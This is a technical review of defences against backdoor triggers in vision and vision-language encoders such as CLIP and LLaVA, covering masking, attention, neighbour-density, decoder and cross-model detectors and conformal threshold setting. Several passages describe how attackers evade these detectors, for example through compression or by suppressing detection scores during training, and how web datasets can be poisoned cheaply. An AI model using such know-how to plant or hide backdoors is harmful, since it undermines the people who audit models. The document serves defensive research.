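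Huang and colleagues added random noise to the images to test whether ordinary damage causes false alarms. The false positive rate rose slowly with the noise on BadEncoder's small images and barely changed on BadCLIP's larger ones.

JPEG compression is a bigger problem. On BadEncoder, detection stayed stable down to a quality setting of 20 (out of 100), where the TPR fell slightly. The attack succeeded no more often at that setting, so compression had probably already broken the trigger in the missed images. On BadCLIP with ViT-B/32, detection worked down to a quality of 40 and failed completely below that. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail, which large images have more of.

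Most photographs on the web have a quality above 40, but an attacker can choose the quality of the image they submit. Compression that defeats the detector helps the attacker only if the trigger survives it. An operator can test this on a backdoored encoder of their own, or send heavily compressed images to a different check.

BackdoorIDS encodes each image about 192 times, though a GPU can process the copies in parallel. Huang and colleagues measured the running time per image, in seconds, on a single RTX 4090.

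| Attack | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.024 |
| Drupe | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.219 | 0.932 | 0.113 |
| BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.201 | 0.883 | 0.104 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 3.225 | 15.113 | 0.994 |

DeDe's times exclude the training of its decoder. BackdoorIDS adds about a third to the 9.9 seconds LLaVA-1.5 takes to answer, but the relative increase is much larger for a CLIP classifier. BackdoorIDS takes 0.2 seconds per image, roughly fifty times as long as BDetCLIP, so one graphics processor can check about 430,000 images a day. It also works when the encoder is available only through a hosted interface that returns embeddings, but it then needs about 192 requests per image.

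The purification method of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uses the same signal in a simpler way. It masks one grid cell at a time and restores it before masking the next, so each shift in the embedding comes from a single cell. This works best when one cell covers much of the trigger. Masking a single cell removes only a small part of a blended trigger, so masking tiles cumulatively, as BackdoorIDS does, is more likely to disable it.

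### Reading the attention instead

An operator who can see inside the encoder does not need to mask anything. DetectViT runs the image through the encoder once and looks for the two forms of hijacking in the attention weights. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the distribution of attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tiles when the encoder builds its summary of the image, and let $H$ be the entropy of a distribution. The two scores are

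$$S_{\text{cons}}=\max_{\ell}\ \operatorname{mean}_{h<h'}\cos\big(a^{(\ell,h)},a^{(\ell,h')}\big),\qquad S_{\text{var}}=\max_{\ell}\ \operatorname{Var}_h\big(H(a^{(\ell,h)})\big)$$

The first score is high when all heads attend to the same place, as with a patch, and the second is high when some heads concentrate their attention and others spread it out, as with a faint global pattern. DetectViT flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small set of clean images. This set has 128 images by default and can come from an unrelated dataset.

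In the DetectViT paper's tests, the method caught all the BadCLIP images on ViT-B/32 at a false positive rate of 0.17%, and 99.1% of the images with the optimised blended trigger at 0.64%. It took 16 milliseconds per image on BadCLIP, mostly for the encoder's normal run. The false positive rate depends on the reference images. On BadCLIP, it was 0.17% with photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist and 8.5% with the same number of food photographs.

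The results for the two scores also support dividing hijacking into complete and partial. The first score alone detected every BadCLIP image and no BadVision images, while the second alone detected 96% of the BadVision images.

DetectViT needs the attention weights of a vision transformer with a dedicated summary token, so it cannot run on CLIP's ResNet encoders or through an interface that returns only embeddings. He and colleagues propose flagging images that affect too many attention heads, which also requires access to the network's internals. Based on their findings, this method should work better on patch triggers than on global ones.

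Huang and colleagues also trained attacks to keep DetectViT's scores low, and concluded that an attacker cannot do this without destroying the attack. The BadCLIP result supports this conclusion, since the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 15% when the attacker suppressed both scores. But the BadVision result does not support it, since an attack that suppressed only the second score still worked on 35% of triggered images, and DetectViT caught none of them.

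## Checking an embedding against clean data, a decoder or a second model

The detectors described so far compute their scores from the suspect encoder alone or with a few clean images. Others compare the encoder's output with something the operator trusts, such as a set of clean embeddings, a decoder trained on clean images, or another model. These comparisons can fail if the trusted reference is contaminated or poorly matches the images the system receives.

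### Triggered images have few close neighbours

Images with similar content usually have similar embeddings, so a clean image tends to have several near neighbours in any large random sample. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (not the BackdoorIDS team) found that triggered images have few, because the trigger moves their embeddings to a separate region. If an attacker has poisoned only 0.01% of the data, a random sample contains almost no other triggered images. At that rate, when a batch of 1,024 images contains one triggered image, there is a 90% chance that all the others are clean.

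The simplest score is the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, written $k\text{-dist}(q)$. A density ratio compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of $q$'s $k$ nearest neighbours, and SLOF stands for simplified local outlier factor. A score near 1 means $q$ is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high score means it is more isolated than they are. This invented example puts five embeddings on a line and uses $k=2$.

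| Image | Position | Distance to second neighbour | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Clean B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Clean C | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Clean D | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Triggered | 8 | 6 | 4.50 |

The triggered image's neighbours are D and C, so its score is the average of 6/2 and 6/1, which is 4.5. Suppose two more triggered images arrive in the same batch, at 8.1 and 8.2. The three triggered images become each other's neighbours, and their scores are only 1.50, 0.50 and 1.50, no higher than the clean scores. The method therefore needs reference embeddings that are almost free of triggered images.

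A third score, DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection), raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions around the neighbour. It does this because a slightly larger radius encloses far more volume in a high-dimensional space, so the same ratio of distances means a bigger difference in density.

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download. They scored each training image against the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with $k=16$. The last two columns of the table give the share of clean images flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the triggered ones.

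| Encoder | Trigger | Attack success rate | AUROC, distance | AUROC, SLOF | FPR, distance | FPR, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | patch | 100% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | blended | 76% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50 | label-consistent patch | 95% | 0.968 | 0.971 | 12.8% | 11.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | patch | 100% | 0.985 | 0.964 | 6.2% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | blended | 96% | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.1% | 62.7% |
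| ViT-B/16 | label-consistent patch | 19% | 0.692 | 0.715 | 84.2% | 79.1% |

On ResNet-50, all the scores work well except on the label-consistent patch. On the vision transformer, the plain distance does better than the density ratio on patch triggers and much better on blended ones. DAO is slightly worse than SLOF on both. An operator with a transformer encoder should therefore start with the plain distance. The label-consistent result on ViT-B/16 matters less because that attack seldom worked.

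The method tolerated more contamination than the toy example suggests. With a patch trigger and $k=16$, the AUROC of all three scores stayed above 0.99 until the poisoning rate reached 5%. At 10%, SLOF fell to 0.63, but raising $k$ to 256 restored it to almost 1. A batch at that rate holds about 205 triggered images, so a triggered image's 256th neighbour has to be clean.

### From training data to incoming images

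All these figures are for images that the encoder had already seen during training. In the notes published with their code (listed on the software index Ecosyste.ms as *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*), Huang and colleagues say that they did not test the method on incoming images, but that it should still work. They suggest using a small clean reference set if triggered images may be common.

The suggestion is plausible because the triggers also worked on ImageNet test images, so the embeddings of new triggered images must move too. But the encoders were weak, with a zero-shot accuracy of only 15% to 17% on ImageNet, and a stronger encoder may arrange embeddings differently. False alarms also do more harm at inference than when filtering training data. The highest-scoring images in Conceptual Captions included placeholders that read "this image is no longer available". Deleting such images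 from a training set does no harm, and the retrained models were about as accurate after losing 10% of their data. A running system would reject a user's harmless but unusual image.

If the system compares incoming images with each other, an attacker can send enough triggered images at once to make them look normal. Comparing each image with a fixed clean reference set prevents this. The set should resemble the system's ordinary traffic, since a rare but legitimate kind of image would otherwise have no neighbours in it.

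Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared this defence with several others on test images in *The Platonic Defense*. Its AUROC appears to have been about 1.00 on two attacks on CLIP but 0.31 on average over seven attacks on an encoder trained without captions. An average that far below 0.5 would make sense if the batches contained many triggered images, because these would then have been close neighbours of each other.

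Huang and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by adding the SLOF score of triggered images to the training loss, to teach the model to make those images look less isolated. Detection AUROC instead rose to 1.00. They attribute this to the penalty affecting only neighbours in the same training batch, while the detector uses other neighbours. They tested this on a single patch trigger. The attack requires control of training, so it is open to the publisher of a fine-tuned encoder but not to someone who only poisons web data.

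### The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues then applied the DAO score to Conceptual Captions without adding poison. Near the top of the ranking, they found many similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is three times the poisoning rate at which a deliberate patch attack succeeds.

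To test whether models had learned these pictures as a trigger, the researchers started from one of the cake pictures and searched for a pattern and mask that would move any image's embedding towards the caption. They pasted the result on ImageNet test images and added the caption to the class list. The encoder they had trained on Conceptual Captions assigned 92.4% of the images to the cake caption. A ResNet-50 model trained on Conceptual 12M, a larger collection of captioned web images, assigned 98.9% to it. That model came from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open-source CLIP models.

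An optimised pattern can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor, so they repeated the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. The two patterns they found succeeded on 45.4% and 13.1% of images. These lower rates support the backdoor explanation, but the comparison is not strict, because the shark searches began from random noise and the cake search began from a real example. The shark caption is also a standard class sentence, while the cake caption is unusual. A picture of a cake matching a caption about a cake is less odd than a checkerboard matching "banana", but it is abnormal for the pattern to override the rest of the photograph on almost every image.

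### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Local outlier detection fails if the attacker can embed triggered images among clean images of the target class, as the Drupe attack tries to do. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) propose a check in *DeDe* that does not depend on where the embedding lies. They train a decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from its embedding, and compare the reconstruction with the original. If a trigger has given a photograph of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder should produce either nonsense or something like a cat-coloured aeroplane.

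An embedding is too small to record an image's exact colours, textures and background, so even a clean image would come back badly from the embedding alone. DeDe therefore also gives the decoder a few randomly chosen patches of the original. These patches supply local detail, but usually miss all or part of the trigger. The decoder has to fill in the rest, and for that it needs the embedding. Chen and colleagues write the error as

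$$\mathcal{L}(x,z)=\mathbb{E}_M\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\big\lVert M\odot\big(x-g(x_{\text{vis}},z)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $z$ is the embedding, $x_{\text{vis}}$ the visible patches, $g$ the decoder and $M$ a mask that selects the hidden pixels. It is the average squared error over the hidden part of the image, and a large error is suspicious.

The operator trusts the auxiliary dataset used to train the decoder. This dataset can be unlabeled. Hou and colleagues say it can be a subset of the encoder's own training data with less than 1% of it poisoned, or a public collection such as CIFAR-10. If many of its images carried the trigger, the decoder could learn to rebuild ordinary pictures from triggered embeddings, and the reconstruction error would no longer stand out.

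Researchers disagree about how closely the auxiliary data must resemble the encoder's training data. Hou and colleagues say that data from a different distribution will do, while BackdoorIDS argues that detectors of this kind depend heavily on the resemblance. A plausible reason for the dependence is that a decoder trained only on small photographs of animals and vehicles has not learned what the encoder's embeddings of documents or medical scans look like. It would rebuild these badly even when they are clean, and the detector would flag them.

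Poor resemblance does not explain all of DeDe's weak results. Chen and colleagues tested it on backdoored versions of DINO, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They poisoned DINO on ImageNet and, in at least one experiment, trained the decoder on 100,000 clean ImageNet images. The decoder's training data matched the encoder's about as closely as an operator could hope for, yet the AUROC averaged 0.78 over the seven attacks. It averaged 0.69 over two attacks on CLIP.

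One possible cause is that the error also measures how hard an image is to reconstruct. A decoder can rebuild a plain sky from a few patches regardless of the embedding, but it will fail on a crowded street even with the right one. A triggered image of something simple could have a lower error than a clean image of something complicated. An operator could reduce this effect by comparing the error with the error the decoder makes when given the same patches and an average embedding, though Hou and colleagues do not describe doing this.

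### Comparing the embedding with those of other encoders

The Platonic Defense uses other encoders as its reference. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models trained separately come to organise images in similar ways because they all learn from the same world. Chen and colleagues measured how often two models agree on which images are each other's nearest neighbours. Eight trained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, agreed substantially, while untrained copies of the same networks hardly agreed at all. If two models usually agree on which images are similar, a disagreement suggests that somebody has tampered with one of them.

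The vectors of two encoders differ in length and meaning, so the operator cannot compare them directly. Chen and colleagues train a small network to judge whether a set of embeddings belongs to the same image. For an image $x$, the suspect encoder gives $z^s$ and $K$ trusted encoders give $z^{r_1},\dots,z^{r_K}$. They use $K=2$, with DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP 2, a vision-language model from Google. The network converts each embedding to a vector of the same size, $h^s$ or $h^{r_k}$, and computes an energy $E$:

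$$-E(z^s,z^{r_{1:K}})=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h^s,h^{r_k})+\beta$$

The network learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with its other parameters. The energy is the detection score, and low energy means the embeddings fit together.

The training method is noise-contrastive estimation, which turns the problem into telling real examples from fake ones. A real example is the set of embeddings of one clean image. A fake one combines embeddings of different images, such as the suspect encoder's embedding of a cat and the trusted encoders' embeddings of a bus. With $M$ fakes for each real example, the loss is

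$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log\sigma(-E)\big]-M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(-E))\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=-5$, an average cosine of 0.8 gives a 95% probability that the set is real, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 5%. Chen and colleagues used four fakes per real example and trained on ImageNet images that they had kept out of the poisoning. The method needs no labels, captions or triggered images.

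### What the mutual-information bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove that the energy must separate real sets from fake ones. If the network learns the ideal energy $E^\star$, which is $-\log p(z^s\mid z^{r_{1:K}})$ up to a term that depends only on the trusted embeddings, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{fake}}[E^\star]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[E^\star]\ \ge\ I(Z^s;Z^{r_{1:K}})$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the trusted embeddings reveal about the suspect one. It is zero if they are unrelated.

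Suppose that every image shows either a cat or a banana, equally often, and that each embedding records only which of the two it shows. The suspect encoder and one trusted encoder agree on 90% of images. The energy is $-\ln 0.9=0.11$ when they agree and $-\ln 0.1=2.30$ when they do not, so it averages 0.33 over real pairs. Fake pairs agree half the time and average 1.20. The gap is 0.88, which is larger than the mutual information of 0.37, so the bound holds.

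A gap between two averages does not guarantee good detection, because the energy may vary widely around each average. A second result accounts for this variation by showing that the AUROC is at least $1-2e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the gap and $\kappa$ bounds the spread of the energy around each average. This bound is 0.98 when $\gamma=6\kappa$, but only 0.35 when $\gamma=3\kappa$, which is too low to be useful.

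Both results describe fakes made by shuffling embeddings between images, which differ from triggered images. Triggered images are in some ways easier to catch. In the example, a triggered cat image with banana as its target always produces a disagreement, whereas a shuffled pair does so only half the time. But an attacker can choose a target close to the true class, such as a similar breed of dog, so that the encoders barely disagree. A trigger may also produce an embedding unlike that of any natural image, and the network's output is then hard to predict because its training included nothing similar.

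In one experiment on a backdoored CLIP encoder, the network reached an AUROC of 0.9999, though this probably refers to separating real sets from shuffled ones. On triggered images, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over the two CLIP attacks and 0.94 over the seven attacks on DINO. These results are good and more consistent than those of local outlier detection, which seems to have done better on CLIP and much worse on DINO. Chen and colleagues did not include BDetCLIP or Subspace Detection in the comparison.

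To test what happens when references can't be trusted, they compromised some of the four references in use. This test used a version of the method that repairs embeddings instead of flagging them.

| Compromised references | Triggered images labelled correctly | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
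| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The attack was blocked when any one of the other three references failed, but it got through when SigLIP 2 failed, even though the other three were clean. The trained network therefore does not give its references equal weight. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 are also the pair that Chen and colleagues use by default. The test does not measure detection directly, but a repair that ends at the attacker's target implies that the compromised references also point there, and the energy would then probably be low.

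### Letting a vision-language model check the label

Xu and colleagues compare labels instead of embeddings. Their method, PRISM, protects an ordinary image classifier that may have a backdoor, and uses a separate vision-language model such as CLIP, SigLIP or Qwen2.5-VL as the auditor. The classifier assigns the image a label $\hat y$. The auditor then scores every class, and PRISM computes how well the auditor supports that label:

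$$\Delta=\exp\Big(S^{\hat y}-\max_{i\neq\hat y}S^{i}\Big)$$

where $S^i$ is the auditor's score for class $i$. A value above 1 means that the auditor prefers the same label. In an invented example, a triggered goldfish gets the label banana from the classifier, while the auditor scores goldfish at 28 and banana at 22. Then $\Delta=e^{-6}$, or about 0.002, and PRISM rejects the label and uses the auditor's instead.

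A fixed threshold of 1 would reject too much, because the classifier often knows its specialised task better than the auditor. If the classifier correctly says "Norfolk terrier" and the auditor slightly prefers "Norwich terrier", by 27.5 to 27.0, then $\Delta$ is 0.61 on a clean image. PRISM deals with this in two ways. It keeps an average embedding of the images it has accepted for each class, and combines the similarity to that average with the similarity to the class text. It also sets a separate threshold for each class $k$ from the values of $\Delta$ seen so far:

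$$\tau_k=\mu_k+\Big(\zeta+\frac{\gamma_k}{6}(\zeta^2-1)\Big)\sigma_k$$

Here $\mu_k$, $\sigma_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness of those values, and $\zeta$ sets how strict the check is. With $\zeta=-1.5$ and no skew, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the class average. With a skewness of 1.2, meaning a long tail of high values, it is only 1.25 standard deviations below, because the low values lie closer to the average.

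Xu and colleagues tested PRISM against 11 attacks on 17 datasets. On CIFAR-10, they report an attack success rate below 1% and clean accuracy slightly higher than the classifier's own. CIFAR-10 is a favourable case, since a general model easily recognises its ten everyday classes. PRISM needs no clean images, but it learns from the images it accepts, so a triggered image that passes the check shifts the class average a little towards the attacker's images.

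An operator with a trusted vision-language model could use it for labelling instead of auditing a suspect CLIP model. Auditing makes sense when the suspect encoder is hard to replace, for instance because somebody fine-tuned it for a specialised task, because a language model was trained to take its embeddings as input, or because a search engine has already stored millions of them. The Platonic Defense is the better fit for the last two cases, since it checks the embedding and needs no class list.

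### Teaching a clean CLIP to recognise triggers

A trusted encoder can also be used to check images for triggers without running the suspect model. *Proactive Adversarial Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2024) uses a clean CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder and keeps its weights frozen. It puts three adjustable word vectors in front of each of two texts, one ending in "clean" and the other in "backdoored". Only these vectors are trained, on clean and triggered images, a technique called prompt tuning. A new image gets the label of the text whose embedding is closer to its own.

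Stein and colleagues used six triggers, each time training on five and testing on the sixth. They used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Unseen trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan watermark | 96.1% | 94.9% | 76.5% |
| Trojan square | 96.4% | 95.7% | 78.5% |
| $\ell_2$-bounded pattern | 93.9% | 94.4% | 78.8% |
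| $\ell_0$-bounded pattern | 96.5% | 87.0% | 73.7% |
| BadNets square | 75.5% | 85.0% | 70.9% |
| BadNets pixels | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Average | 86.2% | 86.2% | 73.5% |

CLIP does not recognise triggers without tuning. When the fixed words "a photo of" replaced the learned vectors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 52%. The learned vectors detect conspicuous triggers well but hardly detect changes to a few pixels. Stein and colleagues suggest that such small changes barely affect the image's overall embedding.

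The drop to 73.5% on a different kind of image is the more serious problem for an operator, because a live system rarely receives the same kind of images as the training set. The detector also classifies an image by its appearance, regardless of how the suspect model reacts, so it may flag a harmless watermark and can miss a trigger unlike any in its training set. The operator has to trust the CLIP model and the choice of training triggers. If that CLIP model had a backdoor, a triggered image could have an embedding like that of a real banana, and the detector would probably label it clean.

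### When the second model has learned the same trigger

Xu and colleagues argue that a model trained on billions of web images is independent of the poisoned data used to train a suspect classifier, and so does not react to the classifier's trigger. This is reasonable when an attacker altered a private dataset, or fine-tuned and published an encoder, because the attacker has no influence on the web-trained model in those cases.

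Comparison with a second model is a much weaker check when the encoder was poisoned through the web. Web datasets are mostly lists of links, and model builders download the images later. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker could buy expired domains on such a list and poison 0.01% of a dataset for $10, or 0.1% for about $10,000. Everyone who then downloads from that list gets the same altered images, so the second model could have the same backdoor. Similar overlap also occurs without an attacker, as in the birthday cake example, where two encoders trained on different collections responded to much the same pattern.

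The audit fails only if the second model has learned the trigger and links it to the same target, because a model that linked it to a different target would still disagree with the first. Two models trained on the same poisoned pairs would share the trigger and the target, so every method in this section that relies on a second model would fail to flag the triggered image.

An image-only encoder such as DINOv2 is a better safeguard against poisoned captions because it is trained without captions, so it can't learn from them to connect the patch with bananas. A label-consistent attack weakens this protection, because the patch then appears only on real pictures of bananas and the encoder could learn the connection from the images alone. In the compromise test above, the network relied mainly on SigLIP 2, which does learn from web captions, so an operator who adds DINOv2 for safety should check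 that the trained network gives it enough weight. One way is to retrain with only image-only encoders as references and see how much the AUROC falls.

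## Setting the threshold and reading the error rates

The operator has to set a threshold to turn a detection score into a decision. Because the operator doesn't know the trigger, they usually have no triggered images to test with and must set the threshold using clean ones. Clean images are enough to fix the false positive rate in advance for almost any detector, but they can't be used to estimate the true positive rate.

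### From the lowest clean score to a chosen error rate

Niu and colleagues score a small set of clean images with BDetCLIP and take the lowest score as the threshold. The detector flags only incoming images that score lower than every image in the set.

Suppose the reference set has $n$ images and a new clean image comes from the same source. The $n+1$ images are then exchangeable, which means that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new image therefore scores lowest with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is the expected FPR of this rule. It is 1% with 99 reference images and 0.1% with 999. The formula holds whatever the score distribution or the quality of the detector.

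Under this rule, the size of the reference set determines the FPR, which is an odd way to choose it. With 10,000 images, the expected FPR is 0.01%, and a single unusual image with a very low score may set the threshold. BDetCLIP's AUROCs of roughly 0.90 to 0.99 on standard triggers mean that the scores of clean and triggered images overlap, although Niu and colleagues describe them as linearly separable. A lower threshold therefore misses more triggered images. Niu and colleagues call their rule relatively simple and expect better ones.

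Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the general version. They compare a new image with the reference images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ through a conformal p-value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

This form suits detectors for which a low score is suspicious. For the others, the inequality is reversed. If no two scores are equal, the p-value of a clean image is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1),\dots,1$. Flagging every image with $p(x)\le\alpha$ therefore gives an expected FPR of at most $\alpha$. In practice the operator does the following:

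1. Choose the FPR $\alpha$ and compute $\ell=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$, rounding down.
2. Score the $n$ reference images and sort the scores from most to least suspicious.
3. Use the $\ell$-th score as the threshold, and flag any image with a more suspicious score.

With 999 reference images and a target FPR of 1%, $\ell$ is 10 and the threshold is the tenth-lowest BDetCLIP score. Setting $\ell=1$ gives Niu and colleagues' rule. If $\ell$ is 0, the reference set is too small for the target. For example, 99 images are too few for a target FPR below 1%.

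The reference images must not be used to build the detector. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) splits the clean data into training and calibration sets, and the operator of a decoder or a neighbour-based detector should do the same. If the operator scores an image against a collection that contains it, the image is its own nearest neighbour, so its distance is too small. A threshold set from such distances would be too strict, and the detector would flag too many clean images.

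Niu and colleagues mention that a defender could instead set the threshold to reach a chosen TPR, which requires a sample of triggered images. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* gets a similar sample from the training data. It uses pairs that are very likely poisoned as the reference set, so its guarantee limits the share of poisoned pairs that the method misses. An operator without the training data has no such sample, and images with a trigger the operator made up may score quite differently from the attacker's.

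### How much the rate varies between reference sets

The expected FPR is an average over many possible reference sets, but an operator has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the FPR for a fixed set, which is $\text{Beta}(\ell,\,n+1-\ell)$ with mean $\ell/(n+1)$. The table shows how wide this distribution is for a target FPR of 1%.

| Reference images | Threshold | Expected FPR | Range that contains 90% of actual FPRs |
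|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | most suspicious score | 1% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th | 1% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 reference images. With that many, a 10% target typically gives an actual false positive rate (FPR) between 8% and 12%. A 1% target needs more images for the same relative accuracy, because the relative spread depends on $n\alpha$, roughly the number of reference images beyond the threshold. Even with 1,600 images, about one operator in 30 would get an FPR above 1.5%.

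An operator who needs a firm limit on the FPR can use a stricter threshold. With 999 clean images, setting the threshold at the fifth most suspicious score keeps the FPR below 1% with 95% confidence, though the expected FPR is then 0.5% and the detector misses more triggered images. Using the most suspicious score as the threshold gives the same assurance if the set has at least 299 images.

These figures hold if the operator chose the threshold before looking at the results. Bates and colleagues derive a correction that covers every threshold at once, for operators who try several and keep the most convenient. With 1,000 reference images and 90% confidence, the correction raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%.

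### When the live images differ from the reference set

If the live images come from a different source than the reference images, the two sets are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose an operator sets a 1% threshold using photographs, but a tenth of the live traffic is screenshots, of which the detector flags 30%. The overall FPR is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. The increase can be much larger. Switching the reference set from nature photographs to food photographs multiplied DetectViT's FPR by 50.

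The most direct check is to score a random sample of recent traffic that someone has reviewed. With 999 reference images and a 1% target, a sample of 1,000 clean images should produce about ten flags. Twenty or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a count that high suggests drift. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) formalises this by measuring drift as a departure from the Beta distribution above.

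To tell an attack from a change in ordinary traffic, an operator can also look at all the p-values, not just the flagged ones. For clean images like those in the reference set, about half the p-values fall below 0.5 and a tenth below 0.1. A small attack adds a few very low p-values but barely moves the median, whereas a change in ordinary traffic often shifts it. The operator can then check which text the flagged images match, since triggered images mostly match the same text, while harmless screenshots match many different texts.

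Pooling the p-values into one daily alarm can produce too many false alarms, because they all depend on the same reference set. Bates and colleagues examined Fisher's combination test, a standard pooling method, with three times as many new images as reference images. The test gave false alarms 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They derived a corrected version that an operator could use.

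The usual remedy for drift is to replace the reference set with recent images, or to keep a separate set and threshold for each kind of image, such as photographs and scanned documents. Each set has to be large enough to set a threshold at the target FPR.

A reference set drawn from recent traffic may contain triggered images, which weaken the detector. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove that outliers in the reference set lower the FPR as long as they tend to score as more suspicious than the clean data. They usually lower the detection rate too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference images are triggered and score lower than all the clean ones. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, it falls in the middle of the triggered images' scores, and the detector will miss about half of the triggered images that arrive later.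 If the threshold is the lowest score, the detector will miss nearly all of them.

Deleting the most suspicious reference images without checking them also removes unusual clean images, which raises the FPR above the target. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person label the most suspicious images, perhaps 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers. A reviewer may not see a faint trigger, so it helps to show the encoder's label next to each image. Several unrelated photographs with the same wrong label deserve a closer look.

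### How many flags are right

A low FPR can still produce mostly false alarms if triggered images are rare. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are triggered. With $\pi$ for the prevalence, it is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

In the masking tests with BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, BackdoorIDS had a TPR of 95.84% and an FPR of 25.76%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incoming images are triggered, the 5% rate that Huang and colleagues used. The detector catches about 48 of them and also flags about 245 of the 950 clean images, so about 16% of its 293 flags are correct. If only one image in 1,000 is triggered, the detector flags about 257 clean images, and fewer than 0.4% of its flags are correct.

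The table extends the calculation to the coarser 8-by-8 grid and to DetectViT on the same attack.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | TPR ÷ FPR | Precision at 30% prevalence | At 5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS, 16 × 16 grid | 95.84% | 25.76% | 3.7 | 61% | 16% | 0.4% |
| BackdoorIDS, 8 × 8 grid | 86.4% | 6.67% | 13 | 85% | 41% | 1.3% |
| DetectViT | 100% | 0.17% | 590 | 99.6% | 97% | 37% |

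A flag multiplies the odds that an image is triggered by the ratio of TPR to FPR, which is 3.7 for BackdoorIDS with the fine grid. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a flag raises those odds only from 1:999 to about 1:270, so a flagged image is still very probably clean. For half the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the FPR has to be about 0.1% or lower, and setting a threshold that strict takes at least 999 clean reference images.

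The encoder could have correctly labelled most of the clean images that BackdoorIDS flags. In the Drupe test on traffic signs, the encoder correctly labelled 74% of the falsely flagged images, compared with 78% of the clean images that passed. On BadCLIP with ViT-B/32, rejecting all flagged images reduced clean accuracy from 61.4% to 46.9%.

A system that processes images in batches, such as a search engine indexing pictures overnight, can directly limit the share of its flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flags are false on average over reference sets and batches.

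This protection requires many reference images when triggered images are rare. In a batch of 1,000 with a 10% limit, the procedure can flag a single triggered image on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, which requires 9,999 reference images. If the batch contains 50 triggered images with very suspicious scores, 199 reference images may be enough. The procedure does not improve a weak detector, and would flag few images or none when used with one.

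### Why published results are hard to compare

TPR, FPR and AUROC do not depend on prevalence, unless the detector compares incoming images with each other. Precision does, and so does F1, which combines precision with TPR:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{TPR}}{\text{precision}+\text{TPR}}$$

Precision and F1 depend on the share of test images that are triggered, so a score from a test with 5% triggered images is not comparable with one from a test with 30% or 50%. The same is true of the area under the precision-recall curve, which some tests on optimised triggers report.

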